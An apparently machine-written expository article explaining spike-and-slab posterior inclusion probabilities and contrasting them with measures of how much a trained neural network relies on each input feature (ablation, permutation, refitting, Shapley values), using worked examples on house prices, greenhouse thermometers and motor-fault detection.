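# Spike-and-slab inclusion probabilities as a measure of which input features a trained model relies on

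## What is a posterior inclusion probability?

A posterior inclusion probability (PIP) is the probability, given a set of data, that a particular input belongs in a statistical model. It comes from Bayesian variable selection, a family of methods that statisticians developed largely for linear regression in the 1980s and 1990s. Biomedical researchers now use these methods to pick a few relevant measurements out of a great many. Statisticians designed the PIP to measure how strongly the data support each input as a predictor of an outcome. The same calculation can run on a neural network. People often want to know which inputs a trained network relies on, and these can differ from the inputs that the data support.

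### Regression with features switched on and off

A regression predicts a numerical outcome y from p features x_1, …, x_p. In the linear case

y = α + β_1 x_1 + … + β_p x_p + ε,

where α is a constant, ε is random noise with variance σ², and the coefficient β_j is the change in the prediction when x_j rises by one unit and everything else stays put. Analysts often start with more candidate features than they need. As Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018), in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, point out, both mistakes have a cost: leaving out a feature with a real effect biases the other estimates, and keeping one with no effect makes the estimates less precise.

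Setting the coefficient β_j to zero removes feature j from the model. Bayesian variable selection represents this choice with an inclusion indicator γ_j, which is 1 if feature j is in the model and 0 if it is not. The vector of indicators γ = (γ_1, …, γ_p) specifies one model, so there are 2^p possible models, which is about a million for twenty features and roughly 10^30 for a hundred.

The analyst then treats γ as one more unknown. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before anyone sees the data, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it to a posterior distribution, which describes what is plausible afterwards. Here the prior must cover both the indicators and the coefficients.

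### The spike and the slab

The usual prior on each coefficient has two parts. If γ_j = 0, the coefficient is exactly zero. If γ_j = 1, it comes from a wide normal distribution centred on zero, with variance τ². On a graph, the prior looks like a tall spike at zero and a low, broad slab. Ishwaran, Kogalur and Rao (2010), in *spikeslab*, credit the name "spike and slab" to a 1988 paper by T. J. Mitchell and J. J. Beauchamp. The prior inclusion probability θ is the probability, before seeing the data, that an indicator γ_j is 1.

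Edward George and Robert McCulloch introduced a softer version in 1993, in which the spike is itself a normal distribution, only a very narrow one. The coefficient has a small variance v₀ when the indicator is 0 and a large variance v₁ when it is 1. Their later survey, George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, explains how to choose the two variances. The two curves cross at a distance δ from zero given by

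δ² = log(v₁/v₀) / (1/v₀ − 1/v₁),

and the analyst can set δ to the smallest coefficient that would matter in practice. With v₀ = 0.01 and v₁ = 1, for example, δ is about 0.22.

As v₀ shrinks to zero, the spike becomes a point mass and δ also goes to zero. George and McCulloch note that under this point-mass form, any nonzero coefficient, however tiny, will enter the model once there are enough data. A PIP of 0.99 therefore means that the data distinguish the coefficient from zero, but it doesn't indicate whether the coefficient is large. Under the two-normal form, the same PIP means that the coefficient looks too large for the spike. George and McCulloch recommend the two-normal form for the common situation in which a linear model only approximates a more complicated relationship.

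### From marginal likelihoods to a PIP

To compare models, the analyst needs to know how well each one predicts the data. The relevant quantity is the marginal likelihood,

m_γ(y) = ∫ f(y | β_γ, σ) π(β_γ, σ) dβ_γ dσ,

where β_γ stands for the coefficients that γ switches on, f is the probability of the data for given values of those coefficients and of the noise, and π is the prior on them. It is an average over everything the prior allows, not the fit at the best values. So adding a feature can lower it. The larger model spreads its prior over more combinations of coefficients, many of which fit badly, and the average suffers unless the new feature improves the fit by enough to make up for it. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, describe this as a built-in "Ockham's-razor effect".

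The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is their Bayes factor. Multiplying each model's marginal likelihood by its prior probability, and dividing by the total over all 2^p models, gives its posterior probability P(γ | y). The PIP follows by addition. In the definition that Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, give, it is

PIP_j = P(γ_j = 1 | y) = the sum of P(γ | y) over every model γ that contains feature j.

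Suppose an analyst predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, giving the four possible models equal prior probability. The analyst finds marginal likelihoods in the ratio 1 (neither feature), 20 (floor area only), 2 (rooms only) and 10 (both). These add up to 33, so the posterior probabilities are 1/33, 20/33, 2/33 and 10/33. Each feature's PIP is the total posterior probability of the models that include it, which is 20/33 + 10/33 = 30/33 ≈ 0.91 for floor area and 2/33 + 10/33 = 12/33 ≈ 0.36 for number of rooms.

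Equal weights on the four models give each feature a prior inclusion probability of 0.5, so 0.36 is mild evidence against including rooms. Adding rooms doubles the marginal likelihood, from 1 to 2, when floor area is out of the model, but halves it, from 20 to 10, when floor area is already in. The number of rooms carries information about price in this example, but not much beyond what floor area already provides. A PIP averages over both situations, so we can't recover them from the PIP alone.

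People often want a single model, and one choice is the median probability model, which contains every feature whose PIP is at least one half. Here that means floor area alone. The median probability model can differ from the most probable model. Suppose the posterior probabilities were 0.40 for floor area only, 0.25 for rooms only and 0.35 for both. The most probable model would contain only floor area, but the PIPs would be 0.75 and 0.60, so the median probability model would contain both features. Barbieri and Berger showed that the median probability model is often the better of the two for predicting new outcomes. Their conditions were fairly restrictive, and for choosing among all subsets of features they mostly required the features to be uncorrelated. A follow-up paper, *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018), found that correlation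 can reduce the median probability model's predictive accuracy, but by less than it reduces the most probable model's.

### How the choice of θ moves a PIP

The equal weights in the house example amount to fixing θ at 0.5. An analyst who expected few features to matter might fix it at 0.1 instead. Another option is not to fix θ at all but to give it a prior of its own, normally a beta distribution, which is a flexible distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The uniform distribution is a special case, and under it, as Scott and Berger show, a model with k of the p features has prior probability

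1/(p + 1) divided by the number of models of size k.

Every model size gets the same prior probability, split evenly among the models of that size. With two features, the weights are 1/3 for the model with neither, 1/6 for each single-feature model and 1/3 for the model with both. The table applies all three choices of prior to the same marginal likelihoods.

| | Relative marginal likelihood | θ fixed at 0.5 | θ fixed at 0.1 | Uniform prior on θ |
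|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Floor area only | 20 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Rooms only | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both | 10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| **PIP, floor area** | | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| **PIP, rooms** | | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The PIP of rooms ranges from 0.10 to 0.50 on the same data, depending on the prior. Changing from a fixed θ of 0.5 to a uniform prior on θ brings rooms into the median probability model, even though both priors give each feature a prior inclusion probability of one half. They differ only in how they distribute probability over combinations of features.

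The choice between fixing θ at 0.5 and giving it a uniform prior matters more as the number of features grows. Fixing θ at 0.5 assumes that about half of the candidates belong in the model, and this assumption gets stronger as candidates are added. Scott and Berger simulated data in which ten features had real effects, then added 1, 10, 40 or 90 features of pure noise. With θ fixed at 0.5, the number of noise features with PIPs above one half was 0, 2, 5 and 10, respectively. With the uniform prior, it was 0, 1, 0 and 0. With a prior on θ, the data inform the estimate of how common real effects are. When most candidates appear to have no effect, the posterior for θ moves towards zero and every feature needs stronger evidence to get a high PIP.

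This protection can also lower the PIP of a real feature. Under the uniform prior, as the number of noise features rose from 1 to 90, the PIP of a real feature with a coefficient of 0.35 fell from 0.89 to 0.05, while that of the strongest feature, with a coefficient of −1.08, stayed at 0.99. The PIP of a moderately useful feature therefore depends on which other features the analyst put on the list.

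### Slab width and Lindley's paradox

Making the slab extremely wide is a serious mistake when computing a PIP, although it is usually harmless when estimating a coefficient inside one fixed model. Someone who knows little about the coefficient's size might choose such a wide slab to avoid ruling anything out.

The simplest case has one estimated coefficient, which lies z standard errors from zero, and a slab whose standard deviation is τ, also in standard errors. From a formula in Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, the Bayes factor in favour of leaving the feature out is

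B = √(1 + τ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(1 + τ²)),

and with θ = 0.5 the PIP is 1/(1 + B). Take z = 3, which an ordinary significance test would count as strong evidence of an effect (a p-value of about 0.003). With τ = 1 the PIP is 0.87, and with τ = 3 it is 0.95. Then it turns round: 0.90 at τ = 10, 0.47 at τ = 100 and 0.08 at τ = 1,000. The exponential can never fall below exp(−z²/2), whereas the square root grows without limit, so a wide enough slab will drive the PIP to zero whatever the data are.

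This happens because the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over all the coefficient values the prior allows, weighted by their prior probability. A slab with a standard deviation of 1,000 puts nearly all its probability on coefficients in the hundreds, which fit the observed data very badly. The values near 3 that fit well get so little weight that they add little to the average.

This is one form of Lindley's paradox, which the statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) separates two readings that share the same mathematics. Lindley's own reading concerned sample size. If the test statistic stays at 1.96 while the sample grows to 16,818 observations, the test still rejects a zero effect at the 5% level, but a Bayesian who began with even odds now gives the zero effect a 95% probability. The other reading keeps the data fixed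 and widens the slab, as in the example above. Robert does not find that result paradoxical, because an analyst who is completely vague about the alternative has no grounds for choosing it. Other works, including *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (Liang, Paulo and colleagues, 2008) and *The Bayesian Way* (2025), call the wide-slab effect Bartlett's paradox.

Vannucci, in *Discrete Spike-and-Slab Priors*, writes that larger slab variances generally favour larger models, but Malsiner-Walli and Wagner write that PIPs fall as the slab variance rises. In the one-coefficient formula, the PIP rises until the slab variance τ² reaches z² − 1, then falls. Slabs chosen to be uninformative nearly always have variances above that value, so Malsiner-Walli and Wagner's statement is the safer guide.

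### Collinearity and the g-prior

Floor area and number of rooms tend to rise together. This is an example of collinearity, a strong linear dependence in which one feature, or a weighted combination of several, can replace another with little loss. If two features are nearly proportional, raising one coefficient and lowering the other leaves a regression's predictions almost unchanged, so the data determine their combined effect well but their separate effects poorly. Predictions for similar houses may still be excellent, but statements about individual features, including PIPs, become less reliable. When features are duplicated, the probability can spread over the copies until none of them looks important.

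The slab can either ignore these correlations or follow them. Independent slabs ignore them, giving each included coefficient its own normal distribution. The g-prior, which Arnold Zellner proposed in 1986, gives the included coefficients a joint normal distribution,

β_γ ~ N(0, g σ² (X_γᵀX_γ)⁻¹),

where X_γ is the table of data for the included features and the constant g sets the width. The inverse matrix is, up to scale, the pattern of uncertainty that ordinary least squares would report. For two standardised features with correlation r, the prior correlation between their coefficients is −r, and the prior variance of each grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). In other words, the prior is widest in just the direction where the data say least.

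The choice of slab prior affects how much evidence a second, correlated feature needs. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner worked this out for two features with known noise variance. The improvement in fit has to exceed a penalty factor before the second feature's PIP goes up. With 40 observations, an independent slab whose variance equals the noise variance, and g = 40 to match, that factor is √41, or 6.4, under either prior if the features are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, it is still 6.4 under the g-prior but only about 3.1 under independent slabs.

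Malsiner-Walli and Wagner simulated 100 data sets of 40 observations each, with nine features and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. Features with no effect had PIPs above one half in 44 to 58 of the data sets under independent slabs with a point-mass spike, and in 2 to 6 under the g-prior. For features with a weak effect, the count also fell, from between 50 and 60 data sets to between 6 and 10. The g-prior therefore reduced false positives mainly because fewer features of either kind passed one half. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner suggest using it where false positives are the main concern, and independent slabs where missing a useful feature would be worse.

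They found a similar gap in real data on 231 psychiatric patients, with 27 candidate predictors of the change in HDL cholesterol during a hospital stay. The HDL level at admission had a PIP of 1.00 under both priors. Two drugs and body mass index had PIPs of 0.81, 0.68 and 0.62 under independent slabs but 0.49, 0.29 and 0.34 under the g-prior, so all three dropped out of the median probability model. Correlation may not fully explain the gap, since most pairs of features had correlations below 0.1. Scale may also contribute, because it affects the penalty under independent slabs but not under the g-prior. They put the numerical features on a common scale but only centred the yes/no ones, such as the drugs.

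The g-prior still requires a value for g, and Lindley's paradox still applies. The common choices that Liang and colleagues list are g = n, where n is the number of observations; g = p²; and the larger of n and p². They also describe a problem with any fixed g. As a model's fit to the data approaches perfection, its Bayes factor against the empty model levels off at a finite value instead of growing without bound. Their remedy is to put a prior on g, like the beta prior on θ.

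### When there are too many models to list

George and McCulloch judged in 1997 that computing all 2^p posterior probabilities was feasible up to about 25 features. Computers are much faster now, but each additional feature doubles the work, so analysts approximate when p is too large. The standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the models at random so that the time spent at each one is proportional, in the long run, to its posterior probability. In the version that Vannucci describes, each step proposes to add a feature, delete one, or swap one for another. The sampler accepts the proposal if the new model is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new model's posterior probability to the current one's. Because the sampler needs only this ratio, it doesn't have to compute the sum over all the models. The estimated PIP of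 a feature is the fraction of visited models that contain it. According to Barbieri and Berger, p such fractions are much easier to estimate well than 2^p separate model probabilities. The main alternative is variational approximation, which uses optimisation instead of random sampling. The analyst picks a simpler family of distributions, often one that treats the indicators as independent, searches it for the member closest to the true posterior, and reads the PIPs off that member. This is usually faster, but both methods can give wrong answers without any visible sign of trouble.

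### Neural networks and their input layer

A neural network is a function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The first layer, the input layer, only holds the features, one per position. Each later layer combines the values from the layer before it, and the final layer produces the prediction. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the prediction error on a set of examples. A network with 20 features and 100 units in its second layer has 2,000 weights between the first two layers, 100 for each feature.

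So there is no single β_j to set to zero. A feature is certain to drop out of such a network only if all 100 of its outgoing weights are zero. Otherwise, its influence on the prediction depends on every later layer and can change from one input to the next. Defining a PIP here therefore requires choosing what the indicator switches off. Other non-linear models raise the same issue, including Gaussian processes, a flexible kind of regression with no linear coefficients. *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes* (2021) attaches each indicator to a parameter that governs how strongly the fitted function responds to one input, and treats the resulting PIP as a measure of that input's relevance.

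## Does an inclusion probability measure what a trained network relies on?

A PIP depends on the data, the candidate models and the prior, but not on any network already trained on the same data. If retraining produced a network that used different features, every PIP would stay the same. A PIP computed this way therefore does not measure what a particular network relies on, although the two often agree.

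### Reliance as a property of one function

A trained network is a fixed function f that turns a row of features x into a prediction f(x). It relies on feature j to the extent that changing or removing that feature changes its outputs or accuracy. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, separate this reliance from the feature's predictive value in the population, which concerns the best possible predictor. A score that correctly describes a fitted model can therefore be a poor guide to the population.

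PIPs describe a feature's importance in the population. They come closest to what Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call structural importance, a yes-or-no property that a feature has if no function of the other features could match the best predictor. A PIP is roughly the probability that a feature has this property, provided that the statistical model is right.

The simplest measure of reliance is ablation. The analyst replaces feature j with a constant in every row, usually zero or the feature's average, and records how much the loss (the average prediction error) rises. The network and the other features stay fixed. The size of the rise depends partly on which constant the analyst chooses.

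Permutation avoids that choice by shuffling the feature's values across rows. This preserves the feature's own distribution but breaks its connection to the outcome and to the other features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance as the ratio

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f),

where e_orig is the expected loss on ordinary rows and e_switch is the expected loss when the value of feature j comes from a different, independent row. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Many analysts report the difference between the two losses instead.

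In a linear model, swapping x_j for an independent value x_j′ changes the prediction by β_j(x_j′ − x_j), and the average square of that change is 2β_j² Var(x_j). Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that for a least-squares fit, the squared error rises by this amount on average, however strongly x_j correlates with the other features. So for a linear model, permutation recovers the size of the coefficient.

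### Shuffled features and unrealistic inputs

Flexible models are more troublesome. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces records of pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate, and its prediction could be almost anything.

Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 observations of ten features and trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks on them. Features x_1 to x_5 had a coefficient of 1, and x_9 had a coefficient of 1.2. Permutation importance ranked these features correctly when the features were independent. When x_1 and x_2 had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above x_3, x_4 and x_5, and often above x_9. In a simpler simulation with two features, the predictions of 100 neural networks differed much more from one another away from the data than near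 it. Shuffling a correlated feature moves many rows into that region, where erratic predictions inflate the feature's measured importance.

Conditional permutation is the usual remedy. The analyst predicts x_j from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions, so the new values remain plausible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a refined version on the same ten-feature design, with 50 repetitions and again 2,000 observations. The reference value for x_1, computed from the true function with realistic replacements, was 0.167 with independent features and 0.033 when x_1 and x_2 had correlation 0.9. For a neural network trained on the correlated data, ordinary permutation gave a value close to the one for independent features, while the conditional version gave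 a value close to 0.033.

Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.033 as correct and the higher value as an error, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure the information that only x_1 carries. But the true coefficient of x_1 is 1 at either correlation, and the formula 2β² Var(x) gives 0.167 for a coefficient of 1 and a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their network explained about 99% of the variance, so it had probably learned coefficients close to the true ones. The higher value therefore better describes how that network uses x_1.

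In other cases the extrapolation error is clear. Borgonovo and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the 506 records in the Boston housing data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, although the total variance of the house prices is only 84. Conditional permutation raised it by 0.72. A neural network trained on the same data was less affected. Its most important features were the same under both methods, but ordinary permutation gave highway access a score about 300% higher than conditional permutation did.

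Conditional permutation has the opposite weakness. The better the other features predict x_j, the less of its variation is left to shuffle. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that conditional permutation can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated features, and notes that it estimates the same quantity as retraining without the feature.

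### Training again without the feature

In this approach, often called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the analyst uses the same training procedure to train a second model without feature j, then compares the two models' losses. Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance" because it depends on two models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

If another feature can stand in for the missing one, the second network will learn to use it, and the loss will hardly rise. In a linear model, the rise is β_j² times the part of x_j's variance that the other features can't predict. For two features with unit variance and correlation r, this is β_j²(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the feature's score. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows the same effect in simulations, where the presence of a correlated feature (r = 0.8) lowered the LOCO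 score of the only feature that mattered.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that, for squared error and the best possible predictor, the rise in error from refitting without a feature is exactly half the rise from conditionally permuting it. In their experiments, the refitting estimates varied more. Two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the missing feature, and this can be a serious problem with neural networks. *MinShap* (2026) reports that in simulations with two-layer networks, 1,000 observations and ten features, of which five mattered, LOCO selected irrelevant features more than half the time.

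PIPs are closer to refitting than to permutation. They compare statistical models that contain feature j with models that do not, and each model has its own coefficients. When a substitute for j is available, the models without j also do well.

### Shapley values and unused features

Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory, divide a prediction among the features. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in v when j joins the known features, taken over every order in which features can be added. The network stays fixed, but the analyst must choose how to fill in the unknown features. For conditional Shapley values, the analyst draws them from rows consistent with the known features. For marginal (or interventional) Shapley values, the analyst draws them from the whole dataset,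 regardless of the known features' values.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the answer depends on this choice. Let f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, where x_1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x_2 always equals x_1. The function ignores x_2, and its average output is 1/2.

- With conditional values, learning x_2 first reveals x_1, so the expected prediction moves from 1/2 to x_1. Learning x_2 second changes nothing. The average of the two changes is x_1/2 − 1/4, so when x_1 = 1 the unused feature gets a credit of 1/4, half of the total.
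- With marginal values, learning x_2 first leaves the expected prediction at 1/2, and learning it second also changes nothing. The unused feature gets zero.

Marginal values do this by evaluating f at impossible inputs, such as x_1 = 1 with x_2 = 0, so they require the same extrapolation as permutation. When Borgonovo and colleagues applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to their Boston regression, the property tax rate of one record got a value of 448, while the predicted price was 6.0 (in thousands of dollars). Some of the predictions used to compute that value were far outside the range of real prices, including one of about −1,000.

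Researchers still disagree about whether to prefer marginal or conditional values. Janzing and colleagues favour marginal values, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work on risk management that favours conditional ones because they avoid unrealistic inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some people welcome the credit that conditional values give to unused features, since it can reveal indirect influence. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. Marginal values are the appropriate choice for finding out whether a model uses body mass index or weight, an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022).

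SAGE uses the same averaging to divide up a model's accuracy instead of a single prediction. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6, only one of which affected the outcome, and conditional SAGE gave the other a clearly nonzero score. They argue that ordinary permutation avoids this error because a well-trained model learns to ignore a feature that adds nothing, and their simulations with 5,000 observations support this. But when Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 observations with a correlation of 0.9, the forests did respond to the irrelevant feature on shuffled data. Researchers therefore have to check whether each network has learned to ignore a redundant feature.

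### Three networks and one set of PIPs

Suppose that two thermometers hang side by side in a greenhouse, and the task is to predict how much water the plants will need. The standardised readings x_1 and x_2 have a correlation of 0.999. The outcome is the average of the two readings plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Three engineers train three networks:

- Network A outputs x_1.
- Network B outputs x_2.
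- Network C outputs (x_1 + x_2)/2.

Small networks can compute these functions exactly. Network A needs only two units, one that outputs the positive part of x_1 and one that outputs the negative part. The three networks have expected squared errors of 0.2505, 0.2505 and 0.2500, so they are almost equally accurate, and their predictions for any ordinary day are almost identical.

The table gives each measure's result for x_1, then for x_2. The PIPs assume 1,000 observations, known noise variance, a g-prior with g = n, θ = 0.5, and data that show exactly the expected relationship.

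| | Network A (uses x_1) | Network B (uses x_2) | Network C (uses both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation (set to average), rise in loss | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Permutation, rise in loss | 2.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 2.00 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Conditional permutation, rise in loss | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Refitting, rise in loss | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Conditional SAGE, share of accuracy | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
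| PIP from the outcome data | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.52 |

The PIPs are identical across the columns because the features and outcomes are the same for all three networks. They are near one half because either thermometer alone is almost sufficient, so the posterior splits mainly between the two single-feature models. More data could show more precisely how the outcome depends on the two readings, but it would not show which network an engineer had installed. A PIP can depend on the network only if the analyst trains the indicators inside the network or fits the spike-and-slab model to the network's outputs.

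Conditional permutation and conditional SAGE do use the network, yet they give the same answers for all three networks. The networks agree on every realistic input, so a measure restricted to realistic inputs can find almost no difference between them. Only inputs on which x_1 and x_2 disagree can distinguish the networks. Ablation and permutation can create such inputs, which is a reason not to dismiss these methods for using unusual inputs, at least when the aim is to find out which of two similar features a network uses.

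Unusual inputs also occur in practice. If the first thermometer gets stuck at its average reading, network A's squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.25, network C's rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and network B's doesn't change. The engineer who looks after network A needs to know this, but can't learn it from the PIPs of 0.52.

### Strong evidence for a small effect

Reliance depends on the size of the effect, but a feature can have a high PIP and a small coefficient, even when it is the only feature in the model. For example, if a single feature has unit variance and a true coefficient of 0.05, and the noise variance is 1, the feature explains about 0.25% of the variance of the outcome.

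With a g-prior and g = n, the slab variance in squared standard errors is n, so the earlier formula for the Bayes factor in favour of leaving the feature out becomes

B = √(1 + n) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(1 + n)).

If we ignore sampling noise, z² is n × 0.05². Take θ = 0.5. With n = 1,000, z² is 2.5, B is about 9.1, and the PIP is about 0.10. With n = 10,000, z² is 25, B is about 0.0004, and the PIP is above 0.999. The PIP passes 0.5 at roughly 3,200 observations.

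Over the same range, a model that has learned the true coefficient doesn't change how much it relies on the feature. Shuffling the feature raises the expected squared error by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, so the model reliance is 1.005 with either a thousand or ten thousand observations. By this measure, the feature hardly matters to the model's accuracy, even when its PIP is above 0.999.

Conversely, a feature with a coefficient of 0.5 explains 20% of the variance, but with only ten observations the same calculation gives it a PIP of 0.48. Sorting features by PIP could therefore put a tiny effect from a large study far above a substantial effect from a small one. Within a single data set, all features share the same n, so the order follows effect size more closely. But PIPs near 1 are too close together to show which effects are large.

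Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about two other methods. A significance test can detect a relationship without describing its strength, and the Lasso (a regression method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero) can keep a feature without showing how much the model relies on it. The two-normal prior adds a size threshold, but it applies to the statistical model's coefficient, not to anything inside the network.

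### Questions about many models

For some purposes, it is a drawback that reliance is specific to one trained network. A scientist who wants to know which measurements matter for a disease doesn't care which of two interchangeable features one network happens to use. PIPs suit such questions well because they average over many models, giving more weight to those that the data and the prior support.

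*Joint Bayesian Inference of Genetic Effect Sizes and PK Parameters* (Martinelli, Rebai and colleagues, 2026), for example, used data from 129 Cambodians living with HIV to look for genetic variants that affect how the body processes the drug nevirapine. It compared spike-and-slab with four other priors that favour small sets of variants. The dominant signal was stable across all five priors, but the ranking of the weaker candidates agreed only partly. The study had no trained network to explain, and the uncertainty about the weaker variants was a useful result.

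Fisher and colleagues developed a different way to describe many models at once. They collect every model in a chosen class F whose expected loss is within a small margin ε of a reference model's:

R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε }.

This is called a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value of MR(f) within the set.

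In the greenhouse example, every function w x_1 + (1 − w) x_2 with w between 0 and 1 predicts about equally well. The function's model reliance on the first thermometer is roughly 1 + 8w², which ranges from 1 to 9 across this class. A good model can therefore do without the first thermometer or depend on it heavily. The PIP of 0.52 also reflects that the thermometers are interchangeable, but it doesn't show how heavily a model could rely on either one.

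When the accurate models in a class differ little in how much they rely on a feature, that range can help estimate how much one particular member relies on it. If even the lowest reliance is high, every accurate model in the class must use the feature. Fisher and colleagues used this reasoning to study COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect it, so they fitted a broad class of flexible models to its scores and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race, sex and possible proxies for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relied on those features as much as COMPAS did. They left open how to compute the range for neural networks, since even finding the network with the lowest loss is an unsolved problem.

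A PIP near 1 supports a similar but weaker inference. Nearly all the posterior probability is on models that contain the feature, so a network that predicts well probably uses it, though perhaps only slightly. An intermediate PIP is weak evidence about a particular network. A low PIP does not show that the network ignores the feature, because ordinary training rarely sets every weight on a weak feature to exactly zero.

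Simulations suggest that measures computed from accurate fitted models often identify the features that matter in the population. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen generated data from known functions and selected the features with the highest LOCO scores, using two pretrained networks for tabular data and three kinds of boosted trees. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the selections averaged about 0.94 to 0.99 when the features had separate linear or threshold effects, and 0.79 to 0.83 when features acted only through interactions. These averages are somewhat inflated because the method was told how many features to select.

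### PIPs as a feature ranking for motor faults

Engineers also use PIPs to choose a model's inputs before training it. *Bayesian and Classical Feature Ranking for Interpretable BLDC Fault Diagnosis* (Bauer and Baranowski, 2026) ranked 26 features for detecting faults in brushless electric motors. Half of the features described the electric current and half the rotation speed. The data set had 184 observations, divided equally among healthy motors and three types of damage.

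One study fitted a logistic regression (a linear model for the probability of a class) with a spike-and-slab prior on its coefficients, and ranked the features by posterior inclusion probability (PIP). It then trained a new logistic regression on the top k features and measured that model's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) on data used for neither ranking nor training. The study repeated this over many random splits and compared the PIP ranking with four others.

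The five features with the highest PIPs separated healthy from damaged motors with a balanced accuracy of 0.920. ReliefF, a method that compares neighbouring observations, gave the best result, 0.923, but needed 20 features. The PIP ranking had less of an advantage elsewhere. With speed features alone, ReliefF reached 0.888 with three features, while the PIP ranking reached 0.865 with seven. To distinguish all four classes, the PIP ranking needed 20 of the 26 features to reach 0.912.

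The top five features by PIP were also fairly stable. The number of features in both lists divided by the number in either averaged 0.83 across pairs of splits. ReliefF scored 0.94, but its lists each contained 20 of the 26 features and so had to overlap heavily, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The accuracies look better than they would be on new motors because Bauer and Baranowski reported only the best value of k for each method. Many observations were also short segments from a limited number of experimental conditions, so the training and test data could be unusually similar. They therefore present the results as a comparison of rankings on this benchmark.

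The test also favors rankings that identify good inputs for a new logistic regression, and it involves no existing fault detector. An engineer whose network already takes all 26 features as input could use the PIPs to design a smaller replacement, but would need to ablate or shuffle features in the existing network to learn which ones it relies on.

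## How can inclusion indicators be built into a neural network?

An analyst can put a spike-and-slab prior on a network's weights before training, then estimate the weights and the inclusion indicators together. Each indicator can switch off an input, a single weight or a hidden node. Which of these the indicators switch off determines whether the analyst gets a posterior inclusion probability (PIP) for each input.

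### Automatic relevance determination

The best-known early method, automatic relevance determination (ARD), gives each input a continuous scale instead of an inclusion indicator. It uses a Bayesian neural network, in which every weight has a prior and a posterior distribution instead of a single value. In the early 1990s David MacKay, who named the method, gave all the weights leaving input j a normal prior with mean zero and a shared standard deviation λ_j, and chose the λ_j that maximised the marginal likelihood. If an input doesn't help to predict the outcome, its λ_j shrinks and pulls all its weights towards zero. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, recounts that ARD won a 1993 energy-forecasting competition with about 150 entrants, and that Radford Neal developed a version that samples the λ_j by Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of fixing them.

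ARD makes weights small but never exactly zero, so the analyst has to pick a cutoff. It also gives no probability that an input belongs in the model. Cai shows the usual pattern with a Gaussian process, where ARD learns the distance over which the function changes along each input. With 120 observations, that distance was about 1.7 for the relevant input and 140 for the irrelevant one. These two values are easy to tell apart, but ARD has no rule for classifying an input whose distance falls between them.

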